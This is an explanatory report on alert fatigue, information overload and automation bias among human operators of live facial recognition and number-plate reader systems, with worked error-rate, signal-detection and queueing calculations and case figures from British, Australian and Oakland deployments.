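# Alert Fatigue and Information Overload in Operators of Automated Identification Systems

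## What does the operator of an automated identification system do?

An automated identification system compares a face or number plate with stored records and reports any close match to an operator, who accepts it, rejects it or acts on it. Police forces use these systems to look for wanted people in crowds and to identify faces in security footage. Border agencies use them to check travellers against their passports. A watchlist is a list of people whose appearance should prompt a response, and the equivalent for vehicles is usually called a "hot list".

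British agencies that publish their rules require a human operator. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) rules out any action based on an alert alone. The outcome therefore depends on both the algorithm and the operator, who sees only the cases the algorithm selects.

### One alert, from camera to decision

A police force might set up a camera in a railway station to look for people who have failed to appear in court. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists six technical stages. In the first, before anyone walks past the camera, the force compiles its watchlist and software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the features of the face. A template works with only one algorithm, so a force that changes its algorithm has to make new templates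 from the original photographs (College of Policing, *Terminology*, 2022).

A man now enters the zone of recognition, the space in which faces are sharp and large enough to compare. This zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view. *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), from the US forensic-science standards body OSAC, gives an example in which the software needs 80 pixels between a person's eyes, so a two-megapixel camera covers a strip only about 1.5 metres wide. The software finds the man's face in the video, makes a template from it and compares it with the templates on the watchlist.

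Each comparison produces a similarity score, a number that rises with the likeness between the two faces. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, requires a threshold above 0.64 at ports in its *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026). A score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person. Each algorithm has its own scale, and the chance that a match is correct also depends on who is in the crowd.

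The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match. If all the man's scores fall below it, the software deletes his template at once and no operator sees his face. If any score exceeds it, the system issues an alert, a notice that the captured face resembles an entry on the watchlist. OSAC recommends that the operator see the captured face, the watchlist photograph and the details stored with that photograph. Seeing the whole video frame also helps, because someone has to find the man on the concourse.

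The man is in front of the camera for several seconds, so several frames of him may score above the threshold. OSAC advises agencies to suppress the repeats, so agencies must choose what to send the operator. An alert on the earliest qualifying frame gives officers the most time, though the picture may be poor. Waiting for a better frame gives the operator a clearer face to judge, but the man moves closer to the exit in the meantime. A short video clip offers more to compare but takes longer to watch.

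The College of Policing calls the next step adjudication. Staff compare the two faces and consider what might have caused the algorithm to make an error, such as the man looking down or eating, glare, or rain. In British police usage, the "operator" is the staff member who runs the system, and an "engagement officer" makes the final decision whether to approach. Both are operators in the broader sense given above, since both judge the match.

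At UK ports, the chain is longer still. According to Home Office procedures, a police officer reviews the image and, if satisfied, refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If the second officer agrees, a description goes to another immigration officer, who approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and legal status. The operator logs every alert, its assessment, the decision and the outcome.

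Operators do all of this under time pressure. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) includes recognition time, the average delay between a listed person passing the camera and the alert. The person keeps walking during that delay and during the operator's check that follows.

Number-plate readers follow the same steps but compare a string of characters instead of a template. Their operators check whether the camera read the plate correctly and whether the hot-list entry is still current. Entries for faces can also be out of date, so a match can be correct even though the warrant behind it has been withdrawn.

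### Four versions of the job

Live watchlist alerts are only one use of the technology, and the operator's work differs a good deal between uses. With live alerts, operators cannot control when alerts arrive or how many arrive together, and the system never shows them most of the faces that pass the camera.

An investigator with a still from a shop's camera submits it for a search of a stored database, and the system returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests these algorithms, distinguishes identification mode, in which a high threshold keeps the list very short, from investigational mode, in which agencies employ human examiners to look through perhaps dozens of images. GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) reported that the FBI's photo service returned between 2 and 50 candidates from a database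 of over 30 million photographs.

Systems return long lists because the correct match may not rank first. The FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a primer by US identity specialists from government and industry, describes a case in which the correct match ranks fourth and ten faces score above the threshold. When the threshold is set to zero, the list fills up whether or not the person is in the database, so the examiner must be ready to answer "none of these". An examiner with a list of 50 has 50 pairs of faces to compare, most of them lookalikes because the system selects for similarity, whereas a live alert gives the operator only one pair.

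Searches of this kind leave time for a second person to check the result. In British police forces, a trained operator assesses the results and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again, according to the UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). When police request a search of passport or immigration photographs, at least two Home Office staff must confirm a match before the department releases it. The Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026) adds that nobody should rely on their conclusion as an expert opinion.

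An automated border gate checks a traveller's claimed identity by comparing their live face with the photograph in the passport they present. This is verification, or one-to-one comparison, whereas identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches many records. Airports sometimes use identification too, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examines its use on travellers in transit. A typical gate calls the operator when a match fails, whereas the system on the station concourse does so when it finds a match. The officer at the gate mostly meets genuine travellers whom it has refused, and no one is alerted when it accepts an impostor.

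In a mobile lookup, one officer does the whole job. After stopping someone, the officer photographs them with a phone and searches the image against a database. The College of Policing treats this as fundamentally different from live recognition because a person has chosen which face to submit. London's Metropolitan Police describe a six-month trial with a small number of trained users on the front line and in custody suites. According to Computer Weekly, the force says it deletes the biometric data immediately if there is no match. An officer on the street has an advantage over an examiner at a desk because the person is there to compare with the result and can answer questions. But the officer also had some reason to stop that person, which may affect how they interpret the result.

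### Error rates, and what they leave out

One of the two rates that describe a live system's performance is the true recognition rate, which measures how often the system correctly issues an alert when a watchlisted person passes the camera. The College of Policing gives the example of a system that identifies nine out of ten watchlisted people, a rate of 90%. Forces cannot measure this rate from ordinary operations because they don't know which watchlisted people the system missed. Instead, they have to place volunteers, such as their own staff, on the watchlist and send them through the crowd.

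The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. The College of Policing, which also calls this the "false alert rate", divides by everyone who passes, while OSAC leaves people on the watchlist out of the denominator. The difference is negligible in a large crowd with few watchlisted people. The College of Policing suggests a ceiling of 0.1%, or one person in 1,000, in most settings. The abbreviation FAR means "false alert rate" in British policing but "false accept rate" in one-to-one verification.

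The threshold affects both rates. Lowering it catches more wanted people but also stops more strangers, and raising it does the reverse. The College of Policing therefore cautions forces and vendors that if they concentrate on maximising true recognition, false alerts may increase beyond what staff can manage. At a border gate, raising the threshold instead increases the officer's workload, because the gate sends more genuine travellers to the desk.

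Neither rate tells an operator how far to believe the alert on the screen. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and the College of Policing's list of terms has no entry for it. It is

PPV = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

At the College of Policing's illustrative rates, a system flags 90% of the people on a watchlist and 0.1% of everyone else. In a crowd of 10,000 that includes ten listed people, it correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags about ten of the 9,990 others. The operator receives about 19 alerts, nine of them correct, so the positive predictive value is about 47%. If the crowd includes only one listed person, the same algorithm still produces about ten false alerts, but the expected number of correct ones drops to 0.9 and the positive predictive value falls to about 8%.

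OSAC acknowledges that, for this reason, even a high-performing system can produce more false alerts than correct ones. It objects to judging a system by its number of alerts, because that count excludes the thousands of people the system correctly did not flag. This is a fair point about evaluating the algorithm, but it does not help the operator much, who spends the whole working day dealing with alerts.

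The number of recorded false alerts also depends on the operator. Under the College of Policing's definitions, an alert is "false" when the operator judges that the two images show different people, and a "confirmed" false alert only after officers have spoken to the person. An operator who wrongly dismisses a correct alert therefore adds to the system's error count, and OSAC notes that recorded false positive rates may be too high as a result. In the following chapters, a false alert is one that concerns the wrong person or vehicle, or an out-of-date entry, whatever the operator decided.

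### Measuring the operator's judgement

Like the algorithm, the operator makes two kinds of error, accepting wrong matches and rejecting right ones. The percentage of correct answers mixes how well the operator can tell faces apart with how ready he or she is to say "same". Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, separates the two.

Let H be the proportion of same-person pairs that the operator calls "same", and F the proportion of different-person pairs that the operator also calls "same". Then

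d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is zero for an operator who is guessing and higher for one who is better at telling "same" from "different". The criterion, c, is zero for an operator with no bias, negative for one who leans towards "same" and positive for one who leans towards "different".

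Imagine that Ana and Ben each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Ana says "same" to 84 of the same-person pairs and 16 of the different-person pairs, so her d′ is about 2 and her c is 0. Ben says "same" to 98 and 50 respectively. His d′ is also about 2, since z(0.98) is roughly 2 and z(0.50) is 0, but his c is about −1. Ben sees the differences as well as Ana does but demands less evidence before he accepts a match. He doesn't need training in comparing faces, though a manager might send him for it because only 74% of his answers are right, compared with 84% of Ana's.

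The formulas rest on the idealised assumption that both kinds of pair produce bell curves of equal width on the operator's internal scale of likeness. They also don't determine where c should be. An operator looking for a man with a bomb may reasonably lean towards "same", while one whose "same" leads directly to an arrest may lean towards "different".

### Too many alerts, too much information, too much trust

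Alert fatigue is one of three problems that people who worry about the human check tend to confuse. It is a decline in the speed, care or frequency of an operator's responses after exposure to many alerts, especially false or unimportant ones. An operator who has dismissed 30 bad matches that morning may only glance at the next one or ignore it.

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can use in the time available, and their decisions get worse as a result. A single alert can cause it. The operator may have to take in two photographs, a video clip, a warrant, several old addresses and a warning marker while the man on the concourse heads for his train.

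Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. It can occur even on a quiet day, when the operator has a single alert and only two faces to compare. The Home Office's rule that an approach must never follow automatically from an alert addresses this danger.

Everyday usage does not clearly separate alert fatigue from information overload. OSAC recommends suppressing repeated alerts to avoid "overloading" operators, but this report treats repeated alerts as a matter of fatigue. British Transport Police caution that a watchlist can grow too big for the staff available, which is also a problem of numbers rather than of how much each alert contains.

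Signal detection theory can partly distinguish automation bias, alert fatigue and overload. Automation bias should lower c, making the operator more likely to answer "same". Fatigue from false alerts should raise c, making dismissal more likely, but an operator who never opens an alert gives no answer to score, so neither d′ nor c reflects the lapse. Overload should mainly reduce d′, because the operator no longer has time to study the faces.

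The remedies therefore differ. A higher threshold reduces the number of alerts but not the amount of information in each one. It may also encourage automation bias, since an operator who seldom sees a wrong match has less reason to expect one. Adding background information to each alert might expose a wrong match, but it gives the operator more to read while the person walks away.

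## How many alerts do these systems produce, and can staff check them?

The number of alerts in a day depends on how many people pass the camera, how many of them are on the watchlist and how often the system errs. If N people pass, n of them are on the watchlist, t is the true recognition rate and f is the false positive identification rate, then on average

correct alerts = n × t

false alerts = (N − n) × f

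Suppose that 50,000 people walk through a large station in a day and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police use and found that it recognised 89% of listed people, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If we take 89% as a realistic value for t, the system correctly flags about 18 of the 20.

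The College of Policing suggests a ceiling for f of one false alert per 1,000 people. At that rate, the station would get 50 false alerts. The laboratory measured one per 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 images, which would give about nine.

| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 people | 17.8 | 50.0 | 26% |
| 1 per 5,700 people | 17.8 | 8.8 | 67% |

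An operator should therefore reject about three alerts in four at the College's ceiling, and one in three at the laboratory's rate. These are averages, so on a day when the formula predicts nine false alerts, the actual number could easily be five or fourteen.

As with the earlier crowd of 10,000, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass by. Half of all alerts are correct when the share of passers-by on the watchlist equals f ÷ t, which is about one person in 5,070 at the laboratory's rates. A force that measures a positive predictive value outside a courthouse can't assume it will hold at a seaside carnival, because the share of passers-by on the watchlist may differ.

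A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the system compares each passer-by with every entry and any of them could match by coincidence. If such matches are rare and independent, false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. Police in Western Australia used a list of more than 4,000 people in 2026, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. By this reasoning, cutting the laboratory's list from 18,000 images to 4,000 would reduce the false alert rate from one in 5,700 to about one in 26,000, though real algorithms may not follow the proportion exactly.

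### From alerts to minutes of work

A force can estimate how busy its operators will be from

occupancy = (alerts per hour × minutes per check) ÷ operator minutes available per hour

Suppose the 50,000 people pass within five hours, one operator is on duty, and each check takes two minutes, including logging the decision. At one false alert per 1,000 people, the operator receives between 13 and 14 alerts an hour. Checking them takes 27 minutes of each hour, so occupancy is 45%. At one false alert per 5,700 people, occupancy is 18%.

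An operator who is busy 45% of the time can still fall behind, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. When a train empties onto the concourse, three alerts may come within a minute, followed by none for a quarter of an hour. The operator can't use the quiet spell to get ahead, because the next alerts haven't arrived yet, and when they come in a burst, some have to wait. As occupancy rises, there is less time between bursts to clear a backlog, and a new burst often arrives before the operator has dealt with the last one.

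Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait for a single operator when alerts arrive at random and some checks take much longer than others:

average wait = minutes per check × occupancy ÷ (1 − occupancy)

| Occupancy | Average wait before a two-minute check begins |
|---|---|
| 18% | 0.4 minutes |
| 45% | 1.6 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |

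The term 1 − occupancy is the share of the operator's time that is free. Raising occupancy from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth to the work, but it halves the free time and more than doubles the average wait. If every check took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion as occupancy rose.

The wait an agency can tolerate depends on the job. An examiner searching a database for a face from last week's shop robbery can leave a request for 18 minutes without harm. A person on a concourse walks about 80 metres a minute, so a wait of 1.6 minutes puts him some 130 metres away before anyone has looked at his picture. At 45% occupancy, nearly half of all alerts arrive while the operator is already checking another. Staff on live alerts can therefore fall behind even when they are idle for most of the hour.

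Adding a second operator can cut the average wait by far more than half. If one operator is 90% occupied and a colleague joins to share the same queue, each is 45% occupied and the average wait falls from 18 minutes to about 30 seconds. The formula assumes that operators don't speed up as alerts accumulate, but a real operator with four alerts waiting may keep up by spending less time on each. In that case no delay would appear in the log, but the operator would make more wrong decisions.

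The officers who approach people may run out of time before the operator does. If a single pair of officers stops each of the 18 correctly flagged people for 15 minutes, the stops take four and a half of the five hours. That is 90% occupancy, without counting any false alerts.

### Recent police deployments

South Wales Police began deploying live face matching in 2017, and in 2017–18 their system produced 2,685 matches, of which 2,451 (91%) were false. An operator who rejected every alert without checking it would have been right nine times out of ten. The force has since deployed the technology more than 150 times, including at concerts and major sporting events, and incorrect alerts have fallen steeply, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025).

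The Western Australian Police Force ran 100 live facial recognition deployments at 43 locations between June and October. According to its report *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the deployments scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. That is about three alerts per deployment, 97% of them correct. Three deployments at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts in total.

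The force gives its error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine errors divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%. The trial's interim figures were 209 alerts and eight errors in some 905,000 scans. An opinion article about them, Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* (2026), argues that police should publish both rates because they measure different things. The rate per alert is the useful one for operators, and 3.1% is still low.

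The Australian cameras produced one false alert per 153,000 faces, a far lower rate than the worked example suggests. At one per 5,700, they would have produced about 240 false alerts, and at the College of Policing's ceiling of 0.1%, nearly 1,400. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, has warned that a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 100 false alarms among 100,000 passers-by, IT Brief Australia reports. The arithmetic is right, but 0.1% is the most that British guidance tolerates and a poor forecast of the rate a force with a strict threshold will see.

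Police in Essex resumed deployments in April 2026 and had completed 22 by late July. Corsight AI, which supplies the algorithm, announced that these had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, or about eight per deployment, leading to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches. The claim of no false matches needs some caution, because the laboratory's rate would imply around 60 in a crowd of that size. The force may have used a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist than the laboratory did, or counted errors differently. Biometric Update doesn't explain why 30 of the alerts led to no intervention. Operators may have dismissed some as lookalikes, or officers may have failed to reach the person in time. Even if all 30 were wrong, 83% of the alerts would have been correct.

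Two smaller operations had similar results. At Manchester's two-day Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, which drew tens of thousands of people, Greater Manchester Police received 34 alerts. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026) reports the force's claim that it has misidentified one person in more than a million scans. At the port of Holyhead in Wales, the Home Office scanned about 7,500 faces over eight deployments in November 2025. Its target false alert rate of 0.1% would have meant seven or eight false alerts, but Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports none.

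Recent police use of live face matching produces few alerts per deployment, so its operators are not necessarily overloaded. Checking eight alerts would take 16 minutes at two minutes each, or 80 minutes at ten minutes each, in a shift of several hours. Any overload would have to come from bursts of alerts, the amount of information in each one, or other duties the operator has at the same time.

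These figures come from police forces and a supplier, and they depend on operators and officers recognising errors. They also leave out wanted people whom the system missed. Researchers at Cambridge University tested the Essex software at a threshold of 55 and found that it recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist, though false matches were extremely rare. At that rate, nine or ten of the 20 listed people in the station example would walk past without an alert. The operator's workload is light partly because the force chooses a threshold that gives fewer alerts but misses more of the people on the list.

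### Shops and stored-image searches

Private use is larger. Facewatch, a British company that runs face matching for more than 125 retailers, says it delivered nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* (2026). That is over 1,600 a day, and the six-month total is about a thousand times the total from Western Australia's whole trial. But the retailers operate thousands of stores. If at least 2,000 of those stores have cameras, each receives less than one alert a day on average.

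The workload could be much heavier for whoever reviews the matches centrally. The company says it combines two algorithms with human review, and its chief executive says the system delivers alerts within four seconds, down from an average of nine in January. If a person reviews each match before the alert goes out, the reviewer has at most a few seconds to compare two faces.

Facewatch also claims 99.98% accuracy, but a shop manager can learn little from that figure until the company explains how it was calculated. If it is the share of alerts that are correct, about 60 of the 300,000 alerts were wrong. If it is the share of innocent shoppers whom the system correctly ignores, one in 5,000 triggers a false alert, and a chain with ten million visits would get 2,000 false alerts.

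Searches of stored images create a different kind of workload. British police run more than 25,000 retrospective face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to Home Office figures cited by Eurasia Review. The time needed to check the results depends heavily on how long each candidate list is and how carefully the examiner reads it. In two hypothetical cases, checking ten faces per search for ten seconds each would take about 700 hours a month across all forces, while checking 50 faces for 30 seconds each would take more than 10,000 hours. A force that counts only its searches can therefore badly misjudge its examiners' workload.

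### Oakland's million alerts

Number-plate cameras in Oakland, California, are the clearest case of a system producing more alerts than staff can check. The city has 290 fixed Flock Safety cameras, mostly on the main routes into and out of high-crime areas. According to the police department's annual report, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the cameras made 638.7 million plate reads in 2025 and generated 1,099,837 hot-list alerts, or one every 29 seconds on average.

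| Type of alert | July–December 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen plate | 187,120 | 620,331 |
| Stolen vehicle | 23,179 | 33,235 |
| Felony vehicle | 2,326 | 3,779 |
| Oakland police's own custom lists | 5,799 | 111,587 |
| Other agencies' custom lists | 28,600 | 330,905 |
| All alerts | 247,024 | 1,099,837 |

The 2025 report assigns several figures in this breakdown to the wrong year. In one place it also puts felony vehicles at 92,326, although its total for official hot lists allows at most 3,779. The 2024 column above comes from the department's previous report, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

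That earlier report, dated April 2025, already called the number of stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts "astronomical" compared with other types. Larger agencies had told the department that they had turned both types off. The department considered receiving them only between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m., when fewer people call the police, but Flock had not yet built that feature. A year later the feature still didn't exist, and the department reported that both types "remain deactivated" because it lacked the staff to respond. The department had decided to deactivate them before the 2025 total of a million alerts existed, so that total did not cause the decision, although some coverage implied that it did.

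The total therefore includes hundreds of thousands of matches that the system logged but never sent to an officer. Stolen plates and stolen vehicles made up 653,566 of the alerts in 2025, or 59%. Felony vehicles and the department's own custom lists together produced 115,366, or about 13 an hour. About 350 people in the department have trained to use the system.

With everything switched on, the stolen-plate and stolen-vehicle alerts alone would have come to 75 an hour. At two minutes each, the workload formula gives a need for three people at their screens around the clock, busy 83% of the time. Under Oakland's rules, an officer must confirm the entry through the state's police network before a stop and check by eye that the plate, make, model and colour all match. The department downloads the general hot lists at least once a day, but the agencies that maintain them may update them more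 often, so an alert can be based on an entry that has already been removed.

Someone then has to find the car. If each alert occupied a patrol car for 20 minutes, 75 alerts an hour would keep 25 patrol cars busy continuously. A city could perhaps provide three more people to watch screens, but providing 25 patrol cars would be much harder.

### What Oakland's count means

One vehicle can trigger many alerts. The department points out that cameras can read the same plate many times a day, and the system can issue another alert each time a listed plate passes. A stolen car that passes ten cameras on each of two daily trips would generate 280 alerts in two weeks if nobody stopped it.

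Rahul Sidhu, Flock's chief strategy officer, said on social media that any department with limited resources would struggle with such a volume. According to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026), Bryan Culbertson, a critic of the cameras, replied that thieves had taken only 3,000 cars in the period and that Flock had sent 70 times as many alerts, which he called "useless noise". His figure of 70 times fits the second half of 2024, when stolen plates and stolen vehicles together produced about 210,000 alerts, but not the 2025 total that the article prints beside it.

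Culbertson is right that repeated alerts inflate the count, but his ratio of 70 alerts per stolen car includes alerts for stolen plates, and people steal plates without taking the car. Stolen plates accounted for nearly nine in ten of those 210,000 alerts. Counting only the 23,179 stolen-vehicle alerts lowers the ratio to about eight per stolen car. Even that is too high if cars stolen in neighbouring cities also drove through Oakland.

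The investor Garry Tan, in *Flock Found More Stolen Cars Than Oakland Could Chase*, draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. He argues that the cameras worked and revealed that the city could detect more crime than it could respond to. His point about staffing is plausible, since the department gave that reason itself. But his argument also depends on most of the alerts being correct and useful, and neither can be established from a total that mixes new sightings with repeated ones. The tenth alert about a car may help a patrol catch it, or may only confirm that the car is still on the road.

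The department logged 425 successes with the cameras in 2025, including 162 arrests, but this record doesn't settle the matter. Dividing the successes by 1.1 million alerts would be unfair to the system, because officers had most of the alerts switched off. It would also be too generous in one respect, because some of the arrests came from detectives' searches of past plate reads, not from alerts.

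The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) provides better evidence on whether alerts are correct. It examined alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. Officers recovered stolen vehicles after 337 alerts. In another 161 cases, they confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the vehicle was not stolen. About one in three of these 498 alerts was therefore false because the hot list was wrong. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that many plates had stayed on a hot list after police recovered the car. The proportion of false alerts is only a rough guide, because the Inspector General found that the department doesn't fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert.

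### From plates to faces

Some of these problems also occur in face matching. Out-of-date entries cause the same trouble, and a better algorithm will not remove them. Alerts can also repeat. A registered sex offender who commutes past a fixed camera could trigger one every morning, even after officers have spoken to him and found nothing wrong. Los Angeles police cars with two camera systems generate two alerts for a single sighting, and a station with overlapping face cameras could do the same unless its software removes duplicates.

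The number of alerts also depends on the size of the network. Western Australia's system issued one alert per 4,700 faces, compared with one per 580 plate reads in Oakland. If a permanent network scanned as many faces in a year as Oakland's cameras read plates, the Australian rate would produce about 135,000 alerts, or 370 a day, including 11 false ones. Police face matching produces few alerts today partly because forces run it from a van for a few hours at a time, so a force that moved to fixed cameras would need to recalculate how many alerts to expect.

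Other features of the Oakland case apply only to license plates. Each plate number is issued by the state to one vehicle, and an officer can compare seven characters in a second or two and be almost certain whether they match. Any remaining doubt is about whether the list is accurate. With faces, an operator may study two photographs for a minute and still not know whether they show the same person, so a hundred face alerts can take far more work to check than a hundred plate alerts. High alert counts also have different causes. In a face system, false alerts increase with the number of passersby who aren't on the watchlist, whereas one stolen plate can produce hundreds of correct alerts.

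Staffing also differs. British and Australian forces send officers with the cameras to respond to alerts. Oakland's cameras run continuously, and their alerts go to a department that is also answering emergency calls. Managers there turned off two types of alert for everyone because they lacked the capacity to send officers to them. That was a decision about resources, not evidence that individual officers had grown careless about the alerts they did receive.

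## What does a match bring up from the records, and why can it be too much?

Every photograph on a watchlist comes from a file, which usually has a number. For example, a custody photograph belongs to an arrest record, and a photograph that US border officers took at an airport belongs to a traveller's immigration file. When the system matches a face to the photograph, software can use the file number to search other databases. A linked record is anything this search finds, such as a warrant, an address, a vehicle or the person's immigration status.

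Some databases share no identifying number, so software has to link their records by name and date of birth. This is less reliable because two people can share both, and one person can appear under two spellings. A number plate can also bring up the wrong person, since it leads to the registered owner, who may not be driving.

The more databases a match draws on, the more likely it is that something on the screen is wrong. Suppose a match is right 95% of the time and brings up records from four other databases, each with a 97% chance of being current and belonging to the right person. If the errors are independent, the chance that everything on the screen is correct is 0.95 × 0.97⁴, or about 84%. With 14 databases of the same quality, it is about 62%.

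### What appears on the screen

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since May 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems do the matching. The Department of Homeland Security's *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in the department's 2025 AI inventory, describes the output as "possible matches with associated biographic information". 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, reports that the records come from CBP, the State Department, the FBI and state governments, and that ICE could later add commercial databases. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, gives a longer list of what officers may see.

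Police control rooms have software that gathers information on a larger scale. Fusus, from the police-equipment company Axon, runs real-time crime centres, where staff watch a whole city. According to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026), just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled. For ambulance and fire crews, linked records are still mostly a proposal. *Human Factors and Facial Recognition Technology in Emergency Response* (Roundtree, 2024) suggests that crews could use a patient's face to find medical records faster.

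| System | What the operator starts with | What it can bring up |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | A face, fingerprints or an identity document, captured with a phone | Photograph, name, date of birth, gender, nationality, immigration file number, possible citizenship, possible visa overstay, immigration judges' decisions, some information about family |
| Fusus | A place, an incident, a vehicle or a description | Video from city cameras, participating businesses, patrol cars and officers' body cameras; number-plate sightings; emergency calls; gunshot detections |
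| Emergency-response proposal | The face of a patient | Identity, medical history, allergies, existing conditions |

As the first row shows, an officer using Mobile Fortify may have a possible match to someone with a possible visa overstay, and must judge both while standing in front of the person. In an email that leaked in June 2025, ICE told staff to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025). An officer on the street may have no name for the person except the one the app returns, whereas an officer at a border gate can compare the result with a passport.

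The photograph the app displays may not be the one it matched, which makes the check harder. According to a government document quoted in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, the app displays the picture from the person's latest encounter with CBP but searches all the pictures CBP holds. The algorithm might match a ten-year-old photograph while the officer looks at one from last spring. The recent picture is usually the better guide to someone's appearance, but an officer who doubts the match can't examine the picture that produced it.

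A wrong match brings up a stranger's file, which may show no sign of the error. The AI Incident Database's *Mobile Fortify* records that in October 2025, ICE officers in Oregon reportedly scanned a detained woman twice and got two different names, neither of them hers. The conflicting names gave the officers a reason to doubt the app, which they would not have had if they had scanned her only once and got one wrong name. The department's inventory still listed testing and an impact assessment for the app as in progress, and it did not record completed training for the officers who use it.

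Police who use Fusus say it reduces the burden on staff. Benjamin Weir, a police captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that without it his analysts could still work with 40 separate systems, but more slowly. A sheriff's lieutenant in South Carolina credits the software with helping to find a man who had shot an officer, by combining city video with number-plate data. Both men make a good case that a single screen saves lookup time, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to read the results. People who can search 40 sources with one query will probably also retrieve more than people who have to log in to each one.

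Earlier sightings can add up quickly. If cameras read a commuter's plate ten times a day, a month of records contains about 300 sightings of that car. How far back an operator can search depends on how long the police keep the data, and Gaitán (2026), in *Audit Recommends New Guardrails for Seattle Police Surveillance Tools*, reports that some retention practices at Seattle's crime centre rest on informal procedures. Seattle police say their software does not use face matching, but it does let staff search video for phrases such as "red shirt" or "black Toyota" and flags possible matches for someone to review, according to GeekWire's *It's a game changer*. Such descriptions fit many more people than a face does.

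A more basic difficulty with the medical proposal is that injuries change faces. Roundtree describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers used makeup to make 106 volunteers look injured, then tried to match them to earlier photographs. The software found the right person in 39% to 49% of cases with mild or moderate injuries and 31% to 49% with severe ones, compared with over 90% for the best-quality photographs. It also returned several wrong people at a time, averaging five to seven in one set of comparisons and 16 to 22 in another. A paramedic could end up with half a dozen medical histories, all belonging to other people, and wrong information about an allergy could be worse than having none.

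### When more information makes decisions worse

Extra information improves a decision at first but can then start to harm it. The psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert drew this relation as an upside-down U in *Human Information Processing* (1967). The first few facts usually rule out most of the wrong answers. Later facts tend to repeat or qualify the earlier ones but take just as long to read, so eventually another fact takes up more attention than its usefulness justifies. The turning point comes sooner when there is less time.

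An operator checking a live alert may quickly reach the point of having too much information. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word record takes 75 seconds to read. In that time, the person on the station concourse walks another 100 metres. A list of fifty candidates with a dozen details each gives the examiner 600 items to read, in addition to comparing the faces.

In 1960, the American psychologist James Grier Miller listed ways people cope when information arrives faster than they can handle it. They skip some of it, filter it by a simple rule, put it off, or give a rougher answer than the task requires. An operator might skip the old addresses, read only the lines in red, or stop at the first detail that seems to confirm the match. Each of these is sensible under pressure, and a filter fails only when it removes a detail that matters, such as a note that the wanted man has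 a twin.

The experimental evidence for the falling half of the curve is less clear than the curve suggests. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, asked 153 students to choose a washing powder from 4, 8 or 12 brands, with 2, 4 or 6 facts about each, so each student saw between 8 and 72 facts. The researchers had asked the students what they wanted from a washing powder, to work out which brand suited each one best. They reported that students chose less well at the highest loads, yet felt more satisfied and more certain.

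Russo (1974) objected in *More Information is Better* that the number of brands distorts the result. A blind pick is right 25% of the time with four brands but only 8% with 12, so accuracy would fall even if nobody were overloaded. He read the same data as showing that more facts about each brand helped. His objection also applies to face searches. An examiner who does worse with 50 candidates than with five may be overloaded, or may just have more wrong candidates to choose from.

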